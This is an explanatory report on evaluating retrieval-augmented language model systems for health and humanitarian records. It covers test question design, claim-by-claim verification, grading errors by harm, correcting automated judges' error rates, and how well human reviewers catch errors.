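*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. In 140 of them, researchers tested the system only offline, on prepared questions or cases. Three studies covered a system in real use.

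| What the researchers tested | Studies (of 157) |
|---|---|
| Answers, using an automatic score | 117 (75%) |
| Answers, using human raters | 94 (60%) |
| The search, separately from the answers | 47 (30%) |
| Safety or harm | 45 (29%) |
| Whether the retrieved documents support the answer | 41 (26%) |
| Support for single claims, sentences or citations | 22 (14%) |
| Handling of conflicting sources | 9 (6%) |

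Every system in the review searches for documents, but 70% of the studies didn't score the search on its own, so their researchers can't easily tell whether a bad answer came from the search or the model. The human ratings are hard to interpret, since only 26 of the 94 studies that used them reported how well the raters agreed. Of the 41 studies that used an automated judge, 15 reported a safeguard against its biases. Health care developers as a whole may test even less, because Zhao and colleagues searched specifically for papers that mention evaluation.

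### Choosing the questions

The best test questions come from the people who will use the system. The agency could collect questions that programme staff have emailed to colleagues, or run a small trial and save what people type, after removing names. It should keep spelling mistakes and vague wording. Someone who writes a question with the document open tends to borrow its phrasing, which makes the passage easier for the system to find than it would be from a real user's question.

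Real questions probably won't include enough of the rare but dangerous cases, so staff will have to write some themselves. A set of 300 might look like this:

| Kind of question | Number | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document answers it | 100 | When did the east clinic's generator fail? | In March, citing the June evaluation |
| Several documents are needed | 60 | Why did night deliveries stop? | Both explanations, each with its source |
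| Sources conflict or are out of date | 40 | Does the east clinic offer night deliveries? | They stopped in March but had evidently resumed by August |
| The records don't contain the answer | 60 | How many women gave birth at home meanwhile? | No count found |
| People state the answer only indirectly | 40 | Do families feel safe travelling to the clinics? | Includes interviews that never use the word "unsafe" |

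For each test question, someone who knows the records should list the facts a good answer must contain, the documents they come from, and any facts the intended reader shouldn't receive. Staff can use the list of documents to score the search separately from the answer. Two people should write this answer key independently for at least some of the questions. If they can't agree on the right answer to a question, there is little point in marking the system on it.

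The set also needs questions in every language that the staff or the records use. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, 87% of which covered only English text. At the agency, an officer might ask in French about an interview in Arabic. Bilingual colleagues can write the same question in each language, and the agency should report a separate score for each language. If the English version works and the French one doesn't, comparing the passages retrieved for each will show whether the search caused the failure.

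Staff should also ask the system each question several times, because a model usually generates its words partly at random and may give different answers. If the system answers correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of seven runs right for only about 70% of the questions (0.95⁷). In practice errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the real share is probably higher. It helps to report both the share of all answers that are correct and the share of questions answered correctly every time. Researchers often score the most common of several answers, which can overstate the system's accuracy for an officer who asks only once.

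If staff adjust the prompt after seeing which answers were wrong, the score on the same questions will tend to rise even when the system is no better on new ones. They should tune the prompt on a separate set of questions and not use the 300 test questions until they have finished.

### Checking one claim at a time

An answer with seven correct statements and one false one is hard to score as a whole, so researchers split it into single claims and check each against the record. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls the splitting step fact decomposition.

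Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a Stanford system that does all of this automatically for text about a patient. A language model splits the text into claims. It has already split the patient's notes into single facts in the same way, and the software stores these in a database. For each claim, a search picks out the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version, and adds the date and type of the note each one came from. The model then acts as a judge and gives one of three verdicts:

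- Supported, if the notes fully back the claim.
- Not Supported, if the notes contradict the claim or back only part of it.
- Not Addressed, if the notes don't mention it. The claim may be a hallucination, or it may be something new that a clinician wants to add.

One example is a model-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The judge found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. The summary said the man was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses had written that it was for a procedure, so the judge marked this claim Not Supported. It marked the claim about his vomiting Not Addressed because none of the facts it received mentioned vomiting.

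To test the judge, the team used two summaries of hospital stays for each of 100 patients in Boston, one written by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that served as judge. The team split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some single claims. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct. When all three chose different labels, other physicians decided the label.

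The labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. The ISI Foundation's system produced answers with 7.6 claims on average. One person working at the clinicians' pace would need around 90 hours to check 300 answers of that length, so people understandably want to automate the job.

On the model-written summaries, the best versions of the judge agreed with the clinicians' final label on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version later published in a journal. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this work than the average clinician.

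That probably goes too far. Their summary compares the judge's score on sentences (92.7%) with the clinicians' agreement on single claims (88.5%). It also compares the judge with a majority vote, but each clinician only with another clinician, who makes mistakes too. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time, their errors are independent and there are only two possible verdicts, they will agree on about 89% of claims (0.94² + 0.06²). So 88.5% agreement suggests that a typical clinician is right on about 94% of single claims, which is better than the judge, though on sentences the two are roughly level.

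When most claims are correct, high agreement is also weak evidence that the judge catches errors. In the bile duct example, a judge that approved everything would match VeriFact's verdict on 90% of the claims. The clinicians themselves often disagreed about errors. On statements that at least one of them marked Not Supported, their agreement was only about a third, which is what a two-to-one split produces, so they evidently seldom all flagged the same statement. An agency that has people label claims should therefore have them discuss the disputed ones, since many of the errors will be among these.

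VeriFact's judge often returned Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed. Merging the two verdicts raised agreement on doctor-written text by 10 to 15 percentage points. Staff can merge them if they only need to know whether the record supports a claim.

Splitting text into single claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and said they had shown no sign of heart, lung or eye-socket infections. The model turned this into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had ruled out an infection around the eyes, which makes no medical sense. However, splitting by sentence was worse for doctors' notes, which contain fragments, questions and instructions. About 20% of the sentences from doctor-written summaries didn't state anything a reader could check, compared with 0.4% of the single claims.

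The judge also depends on its own search. Its accuracy was still improving at 50 facts per claim, the most the team's hardware allowed. If the agency built such a judge and its search missed the midwife's transcript, the judge would mark a correct statement about the checkpoint as unsupported.

VeriFact treats whatever is in the chart as true, and checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer left out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* addresses omissions by scoring summaries on whether facts are present, and reports that a panel of model judges can reproduce physicians' judgements of this. The agency can score answers the same way, using the list of required facts in its answer key.

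### Grading errors by harm

Tests should grade errors by severity, because the wrong dose of a drug can do more harm than the wrong month for a generator failure. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors grade the errors in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. The team tried 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts and workflows, on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

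| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is much more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The hallucination rate of 1.47% amounted to about one major hallucination for every five notes, so such a low percentage can mislead. About 30% of the hallucinations contradicted something that came up in the consultation.

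The team then rated the risk from each major error by combining its likelihood with its consequences. Likelihood runs from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). Consequences run from minor, such as brief discomfort for one patient, to catastrophic, such as several deaths, with a single death counted as major. The scale therefore accounts for how many people an error affects. This is useful for an aid agency because a false statement that a road is safe could affect everyone who uses the clinic, while an error in one patient's chart usually harms only that patient.

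With a revised prompt, major hallucinations across 25 notes fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. But when the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, there were 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Any change to a prompt or workflow needs a new test, even if it looks like an obvious improvement.

The fall from four to one could easily be chance, and the team kept revising its prompts after seeing the errors on a small set of transcripts. The consultations were mock ones, the model dates from 2023, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the original prompts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports a review of 30 summarisation studies in which hallucination rates ranged from the team's 1.47% to 61.6%. This range presumably reflects differences in definitions and texts as well as models. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risks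 to patients.

### A good average can hide failures on protection

The errors may also cluster in the subjects that matter most. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (April 2026). They gave 46 model configurations 150 invented interviews in which a refugee describes what the camp's aid has failed to provide. The models had to pick the speaker's main need from nine categories, such as food, physical safety or "other". Two experienced coders of humanitarian interviews had already done the same task, and a lead researcher settled the 5.3% of transcripts on which they disagreed. Each model coded every transcript seven times, and its most common choice counted as its final one.

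The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

If a model disagrees with the experts on 10% of transcripts and would be expected to disagree on 85% by chance, α is 1 − 0.10/0.85, or about 0.88. By convention, an α of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest α, 0.922, and matched the experts in 92.6% of its codings. The reliable models also gave the same code in all seven runs, whereas Mistral Large 3 gave two or three different codes for a third of the transcripts.

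The results are worse when broken down by subject. Marston and colleagues examined 14 of the reliable models and found that physical safety caused a disproportionate share of errors for 13 of them, income for 11, water and sanitation for 10, and medical treatment for only three. (Their results table gives even higher counts for the first three subjects.) Six of the models were also weak at recognising discrimination. If a speaker couldn't get treatment because of who they were, these models tended to code the problem as a need for medical care. An agency relying on that code might send more medicine to a clinic that turns people away.

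The researchers attribute this to how often people state these needs indirectly, sometimes because naming them is dangerous. For example, a father who fears the men near a well might say only that his daughters no longer fetch water, and a model could easily record this as a need for water. Some models made cruder mistakes, such as choosing education because the speaker mentioned children.

High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a less common type of case. Suppose 900 of 1,000 interviews concern food or medicine and the other 100 concern violence or discrimination. A model that codes 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly has an overall accuracy of (855 + 60)/1,000, or 91.5%, even though it miscodes 40 of the 100 interviews about violence or discrimination.

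Choosing a model may involve a trade-off that Marston and colleagues play down. They recommend GPT-oss-120b for agencies that want to keep interviews on their own servers, because it was the only open-weight model that chose a completely irrelevant category less than 1% of the time. But it was weak at recognising discrimination. Gemma 4 31B, another open-weight model, was strong at this and chose a completely irrelevant category only slightly more often, 1.2% of the time. For the agency's transcripts, Gemma looks like the better model to try first.

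Even this comparison rests on only the 19 transcripts that tested discrimination. A model counted as strong if it got more than 91% of them right (at least 18) and as weak if it got less than 80% right (15 or fewer), so a strong model and a weak one could differ by as few as three transcripts.

A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 with reasoning off and 0.838 with it on, so an agency that tests one setting and then switches to a cheaper one has not tested the system it is using.

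The interviews were all in English and less messy than real ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote them from the researchers' outlines. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, also offers AI coding in its own software. Sorting an interview into a category is easier than answering a question from hundreds of interviews, but the weakness probably affects question answering too, because a search for "safety" may not find the father's remark about water. The agency should therefore report its score on questions about violence, discrimination and income separately from the average.

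### Experts, text metrics and model judges

In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*, Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of scoring reports for the UN's peacebuilding work. Their system collected news, conflict data, humanitarian reports and economic figures for a country, retrieved the ten most relevant items and wrote a report from them. They produced 60 reports by running each of 15 combinations of country and period with two models (GPT-4o and Llama 3) and two prompts.

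Two senior UNDP staff answered seven yes-or-no questions about each report, and the researchers put the same questions to three language models. They also computed several automatic text metrics. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and the ranges cover the averages for different groups of reports.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| UNDP experts | 0.60–0.64 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.93–1.00 |
| Claude 2 as judge | 0.95–0.98 |
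| Llama 3 as judge | 0.78–0.82 |
| Claims checked against Google results | 0.73–0.91 |
| Claims checked against the system's own evidence | 0.60–0.69 |
| Coherence | 0.79–0.84 |
| Political neutrality | 0.99 |

GPT-4o gave its own reports a perfect score, while the experts gave both kinds of report less than two-thirds of the points. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, so their scores aren't exact either, but that can't explain such a large gap. These models are all old now, and newer ones may judge better.

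Part of the problem is that the questions cover relevance, completeness and repetition, but not whether the evidence supports a report's claims. A report full of hallucinations could therefore get full marks from a judge. The reports that scored highest when checked against Google, at 0.91, scored lowest against the documents the system had retrieved, at 0.60. Llama 3 had apparently included many true statements that did not come from those documents. Every group scored 0.99 on neutrality, so that metric did not help in choosing between them.

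Nemkova and colleagues also report that the experts and the model judges flagged different faults. The experts objected to repetition and to reports with more than 10% irrelevant material. Two of the model judges marked reports down on nearly the same criterion, worded as whether more than 90% of the material was relevant, so the disagreement may come as much from wording as from priorities. A model judge is easier to check when the question is narrower, such as whether a given passage supports a given claim.

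### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose the agency puts its 300 questions to the system once each and reviewers find no serious error. The system may still make them. If it makes serious errors at a rate p, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in 300 answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. A system with an error rate of 1% would therefore pass this test about one time in 20. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of answers, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

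The 1% is an upper limit rather than a best guess, but it may still be too high. If staff ask 200 questions a day, a 1% error rate would mean two serious errors daily. One serious error among the 300 answers would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without a serious error.

The rule can also understate the possible error rate if staff apply it carelessly. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but these aren't independent, and the limit for new questions is closer to 3/30, or 10%. The limit for any one kind of question depends on how many of that kind are in the set, so with 40 questions about indirectly stated dangers, it is 3/40, or 7.5%. If reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, the overall limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

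### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Checking 3,000 answers by hand is more than most agencies can manage, so they will be tempted to use an automated judge. *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of patient records much as clinicians did, with a correlation of about 0.82. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the physicians.

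The share of answers that a judge flags is not the error rate, because the judge misses some bad answers and flags some good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true error rate is p, then

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

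Suppose the judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Then

p = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75,

which is about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are bad. The judge flags 75 of them, along with 45 of the 907 good answers, for a total of 120. It passes 18 or 19 bad answers.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the specificity, because good answers far outnumber bad ones. If the agency measured the 95% on only 100 good answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The corrected error rate would then be between about 1% and 13%, a range too wide to be useful. A negative result means at least one of the inputs is wrong, usually because the agency measured the judge on a different kind of answer.

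The agency has to measure both figures again whenever it changes the model that writes the answers. Suppose a new model makes subtler errors and the judge catches only half of them. If the judge still flags 12% of answers, the old formula still gives an error rate of 9.3%, but the true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.45, or about 16%. Errors would have risen by two-thirds without the staff seeing any change. The MedPriv-Bench judge had this kind of problem, since it undercounted leaks for most models but overcounted them for GPT-5-mini.

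A new type of record can also change the judge's accuracy. When Chung and colleagues tested doctor-written summaries instead of model-written ones, agreement on single claims fell from 88.8% to 79.2%, even after they merged the two negative verdicts. The doctors had included things they knew from the bedside or from notes that weren't in the collection. All the records in that test also came from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, mainly from intensive care (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). A judge that works on those notes may do badly on interviews with displaced people.

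Changes to the judge itself need the same check. *Artificial Authority* reports that adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o and some other models worse judges, although such examples often help models.

For each check, people should label a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. If they look only at flagged answers, they will learn how many of the alarms are false but not how many errors the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 120 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers read 60 of these and find 37 bad ones, then read 200 of the 880 it passed and find four. The estimated number of bad answers is

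120 × 37/60 + 880 × 4/200 = 74 + 17.6,

or about 92 in 1,000. This gives the error rate directly, without relying on sensitivity or specificity figures from an earlier test. The weak point is the four bad answers among those the judge had passed. Had the reviewers found eight, the estimate would have been about 109 in 1,000, so most of any extra reviewing time should go to answers that the judge considers fine.

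## Having people check the answers

Organisations that use a language model to answer questions about their records usually promise that a person will check its answers, but this can mean several things. The programme officer can check each answer against its sources before she uses it. A specialist who knows the district can check every answer before anyone else reads it, much as Home Office staff in the UK checked AI summaries of asylum interviews. A colleague can check a sample of answers afterwards. Or a panel can discuss whether the conclusions are sound without checking individual answers.

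| Who checks what | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, each answer | Claims that clash with what the user knows | Omissions, and plausible errors on unfamiliar subjects | Minutes per answer, which eat into the time saved |
| A specialist, all output before release | Unsupported claims and facts out of context | Omissions, unless the specialist also searches the records | Specialist time for every answer, and a delay |
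| A second person, a sample | Recurring faults, and roughly how common they are | Individual errors outside the sample | Small, and easy to adjust |
| A panel, the conclusions | Conclusions that don't fit the members' experience | Invented details behind a plausible conclusion | A day or so of senior people's time |

A chat system leaves most of the checking to the user, because few people will wait a day for a specialist to approve an answer. Checking takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Unwanted drafts also waste time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never got a response. The 75 staff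 in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts.

Checking a sample takes far less time than checking every answer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). At 4.5 minutes per note, evaluating those 356 would take about 27 hours, compared with 566 hours for all the notes. A random sample can show how often the system makes errors, but the other notes in this pilot got no formal evaluation, so any errors in them were left to the doctor who signed the note.

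### Errors that doctors let through

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the bad drafts on average and that only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

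epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the drafts that contained errors unedited. They missed the errors in about 67% of these drafts, so they must have edited another 22% to 32% without fixing the error. An organisation that treats edits as evidence of checking will overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

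This was a small study with only four errors, and no real patient depended on the replies. More than a fifth of the drafts were bad, so the doctors saw errors much more often than they would with a good system. People probably catch fewer errors when errors are rare, because they get used to approving what they check.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects other published catch rates. The doctors in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, roughly the same as for false statements. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports, averaging 61.8%. Missing words are easier to spot than missing information because a sentence that lacks a word often looks wrong on its own.

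Review can work much better than this. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The agency shouldn't expect the same success with a language model, because the model's errors are usually fluent and plausible, while speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that a careful reader can spot.

### Automation bias

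People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a bad suggestion than of how much harm a product would do.

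Trained reviewers can still be misled by a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases had errors, so if they did as well as the other group on the cases without errors, they lost about 28 points on the rest. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

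One remedy is to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Inaccurate predictions made their treatment decisions worse, and withholding those predictions reversed part of this effect. But when the AI gave no prediction, clinicians became more likely to undertreat patients who needed intervention. This happened only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. Some people may take a missing answer as reassurance, which is another reason for a system that withholds an answer to state that it found no evidence either way.

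Some trials have found little sign of automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy got worse after AI help in only 0.6% of observations. However, that share is of all observations, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often a wrong suggestion misled someone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors with help evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

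There is little evidence from everyday use. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI note-taking in clinics mostly measure time and workload, not whether doctors catch errors or even review the notes.

### Do links to the source help?

A user checking an answer from the agency's 1,200 documents needs to know where to look. Duke University's Scout, which answers questions about patient charts, attaches a link to each claim and shows the relevant passage on a card. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, tested it with 20 clinical staff from seven specialties. Each participant worked through ten patients' charts, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record software, and the order of the two methods was random. Participants using Scout were told to verify their work. Senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which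 method had produced them.

| | Record software alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Participants' rating of their own performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Scout cut the time by 37.6%. On scales from 0 to 10, accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61) and completeness was 0.84 points higher (0.44 to 1.24). The interval for accuracy rules out an average loss of more than about 0.2 points. Participants still thought they had done slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves.

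The trial can't show whether the links changed how people checked, because nobody used a version of Scout without links, and the main results don't include how often participants opened them. Participants can't have checked everything. When the team examined five of Scout's outputs, it found 187 claims, or about 37 per output. If those outputs were typical, a participant who took six minutes had less than ten seconds per claim, even ignoring the time spent typing the request and waiting for the answer. The clinicians who labelled claims for VeriFact took about 2.4 minutes per judgement. Links must make checking faster, but probably not fast enough to check each claim in under ten seconds.

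The work may have stayed accurate mainly because Scout was usually right. An automated judge flagged 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, but reviewers found support in the chart for 11 of them. Of the remaining six, two were true but lacked a proper citation. With so few errors to catch, a careless reviewer would be nearly as accurate as a careful one. Users also can't be relied on to report errors unprompted. In a three-month pilot, 213 users submitted 6,641 queries and rated only 277 responses (4.2%).

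### Citations that mislead

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what doctors do when a wrong answer comes with cited evidence. In the study, 46 doctors who treat skin conditions answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. The doctors had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

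Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so they lost a right answer in only 3% of the 736 decisions. The picture is much worse in the 48 decisions where the doctor had started out right and CORA was wrong:

| The doctor's view of the citations | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No citation supports CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
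| At least one citation supports it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, the doctor adopted the correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34.0% of the time if they didn't.

The software required these doctors to rate each citation before continuing, so they were not skipping the citations. Chanda and colleagues think the doctors were misled by passages that were about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. Getting users to open the links may therefore not be enough.

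The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers had convincing citations. Doctors may also have judged CORA's citations more generously because its answer had already persuaded them. The software hid the names of the sources, so the doctors couldn't discount a weak one. An experiment that randomly paired right and wrong answers with good and bad citations would settle much of this. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of non-experts in which citations raised people's stated trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

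On balance, the agency should provide links, because without them the officer would have to search the collection to check a single sentence, and in practice she wouldn't. But it shouldn't count an answer as checked just because it has links or someone opened them. Suppose the system writes that the generator was the only reason night deliveries stopped, and cites the June evaluation. The officer may open the link, read about the generator and accept the claim, even though the passage may not rule out other reasons. She needs to find the words that establish the whole claim, including "only".

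### Warning labels

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false answers and found that general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took diagnostic advice. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general but were still influenced by the specific false claims they read.

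Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning may make a busy person doubt an answer, but if they have no quick way to check it, they may use it anyway. Sources seem to work better than warnings because they make answers quicker to check. Explanations can backfire because they make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

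Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. When researchers described the kinds of case in which an AI system tended to fail, people detected more of its errors in three domains. The evidence is limited, and most of the studies in the review measured only whether people relied on the answer. When a warning didn't work, these studies can't show whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it but didn't check.

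The agency could use its own test results to write such warnings. A notice beside any displacement figure could read, for example, "This system often confuses new displacements with the number of people still displaced. Check which one the source counts." A notice won't necessarily protect the agency if its system gives someone false information. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

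### How UNFPA checked an evaluation

In May 2026, UNFPA described an unusually thorough procedure from an evaluation of its humanitarian work between 2019 and 2025. The evaluators had more than 1,500 documents from 15 countries, many in French or Spanish, and had conducted over 600 interviews and group discussions. They tried two tools and chose Google's NotebookLM for most of the work, partly because it handled the languages well. UNFPA's contract barred Google from keeping the data or using it for anything else.

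The team removed personal identifiers from the transcripts before uploading them. NotebookLM summarised the transcripts and suggested recurring themes, while evaluators separately coded the material by hand against an agreed list of topics. The tool also extracted relevant passages from the documents by country, period and the assumption under evaluation. Later it compared countries and identified where sources agreed or conflicted, so that evaluators could look more closely.

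Evaluators checked every output against the original sources and corrected or discarded those that were inaccurate or biased. The evaluation managers discussed the analysis at a workshop right after data collection, and the evaluation's reference group reviewed the findings that AI had helped to produce at a second workshop. An annex to the final report describes which tools the team used at each stage and how. The work followed UNFPA's AI strategy and the *Ethical Principles for Harnessing AI in United Nations Evaluations*, which the UN's network of evaluators, UNEG, issued in 2025.

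UNFPA reports a saving of $12,000 and says the tools' analysis could be superficial. It does not give an error rate or say how many outputs the evaluators corrected or discarded, so readers cannot tell how many errors the team found or missed. It is also unclear whether the $12,000 accounts for the time spent checking.

The evaluators coded transcripts by hand, so they could have compared their themes with the tool's and counted what each had missed. This would have been especially useful for finding omissions, which are hard to spot by reading an AI summary. The workshops are a weaker check on details. A reference group that knows the programmes will probably question a surprising conclusion, but it is unlikely to notice that a quotation came from the wrong country.

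### How many errors are left

Suppose an agency's system gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. If the users catch a share c of the errors, the number left is

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − c).

If 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong and users catch about one in three errors, as in Biro's simulation, they catch 167 and miss 333. Review then lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.3%. If users caught 50.4% of the errors, as the clinicians who had the source beside them did, they would miss 248. At 4.5 minutes per answer, checking all 10,000 takes 750 hours, or about four and a half hours for each of the 167 errors caught.

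If a second reviewer also catches a third of the errors, independently of the first, the second review would catch another 111 of the 500 errors and leave 500 × (2/3)², or about 222.

A second reviewer will usually catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than the first reviewer caught of the original ones, because the errors the first reviewer missed tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of 500 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 60% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches only one in 15. The first reviewer catches a third of all the errors, leaving about 333. After the second review, 250 × 0.4² = 40 easy errors and 250 × (14/15)² ≈ 218 hard ones remain, for a total of 258. The second reviewer has caught about 75 errors, instead of the 111 they would have caught if they had also found a third.

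The second reviewer catches fewer errors if they can see that the first has approved the answer. If they take the first reviewer's word half the time, they catch only about 38 errors, and 296 of the original 500 get through. The second review would then take nearly 20 hours per error caught. The figure of half is an assumption, but the radiologists in Dratsch's study did far worse when they were shown a wrong rating, and a colleague's approval could easily have a similar effect.

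Second reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the first one. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *CARE* (2026) scored a system for flagging errors in medical summaries against two clinicians' lists of omissions. On one set of notes, the score for undetected omissions was 6.7% with one clinician's list and 21.0% with the other's. Disagreements like this take time to resolve, but they show where reviewers need clearer instructions. It also makes sense to give the two reviewers different jobs. One could check the claims in the answer while the other searches the records for what it left out. Since a full second review is expensive, the agency could limit it to answers about medicines, violence or anything else where a mistake would be serious.

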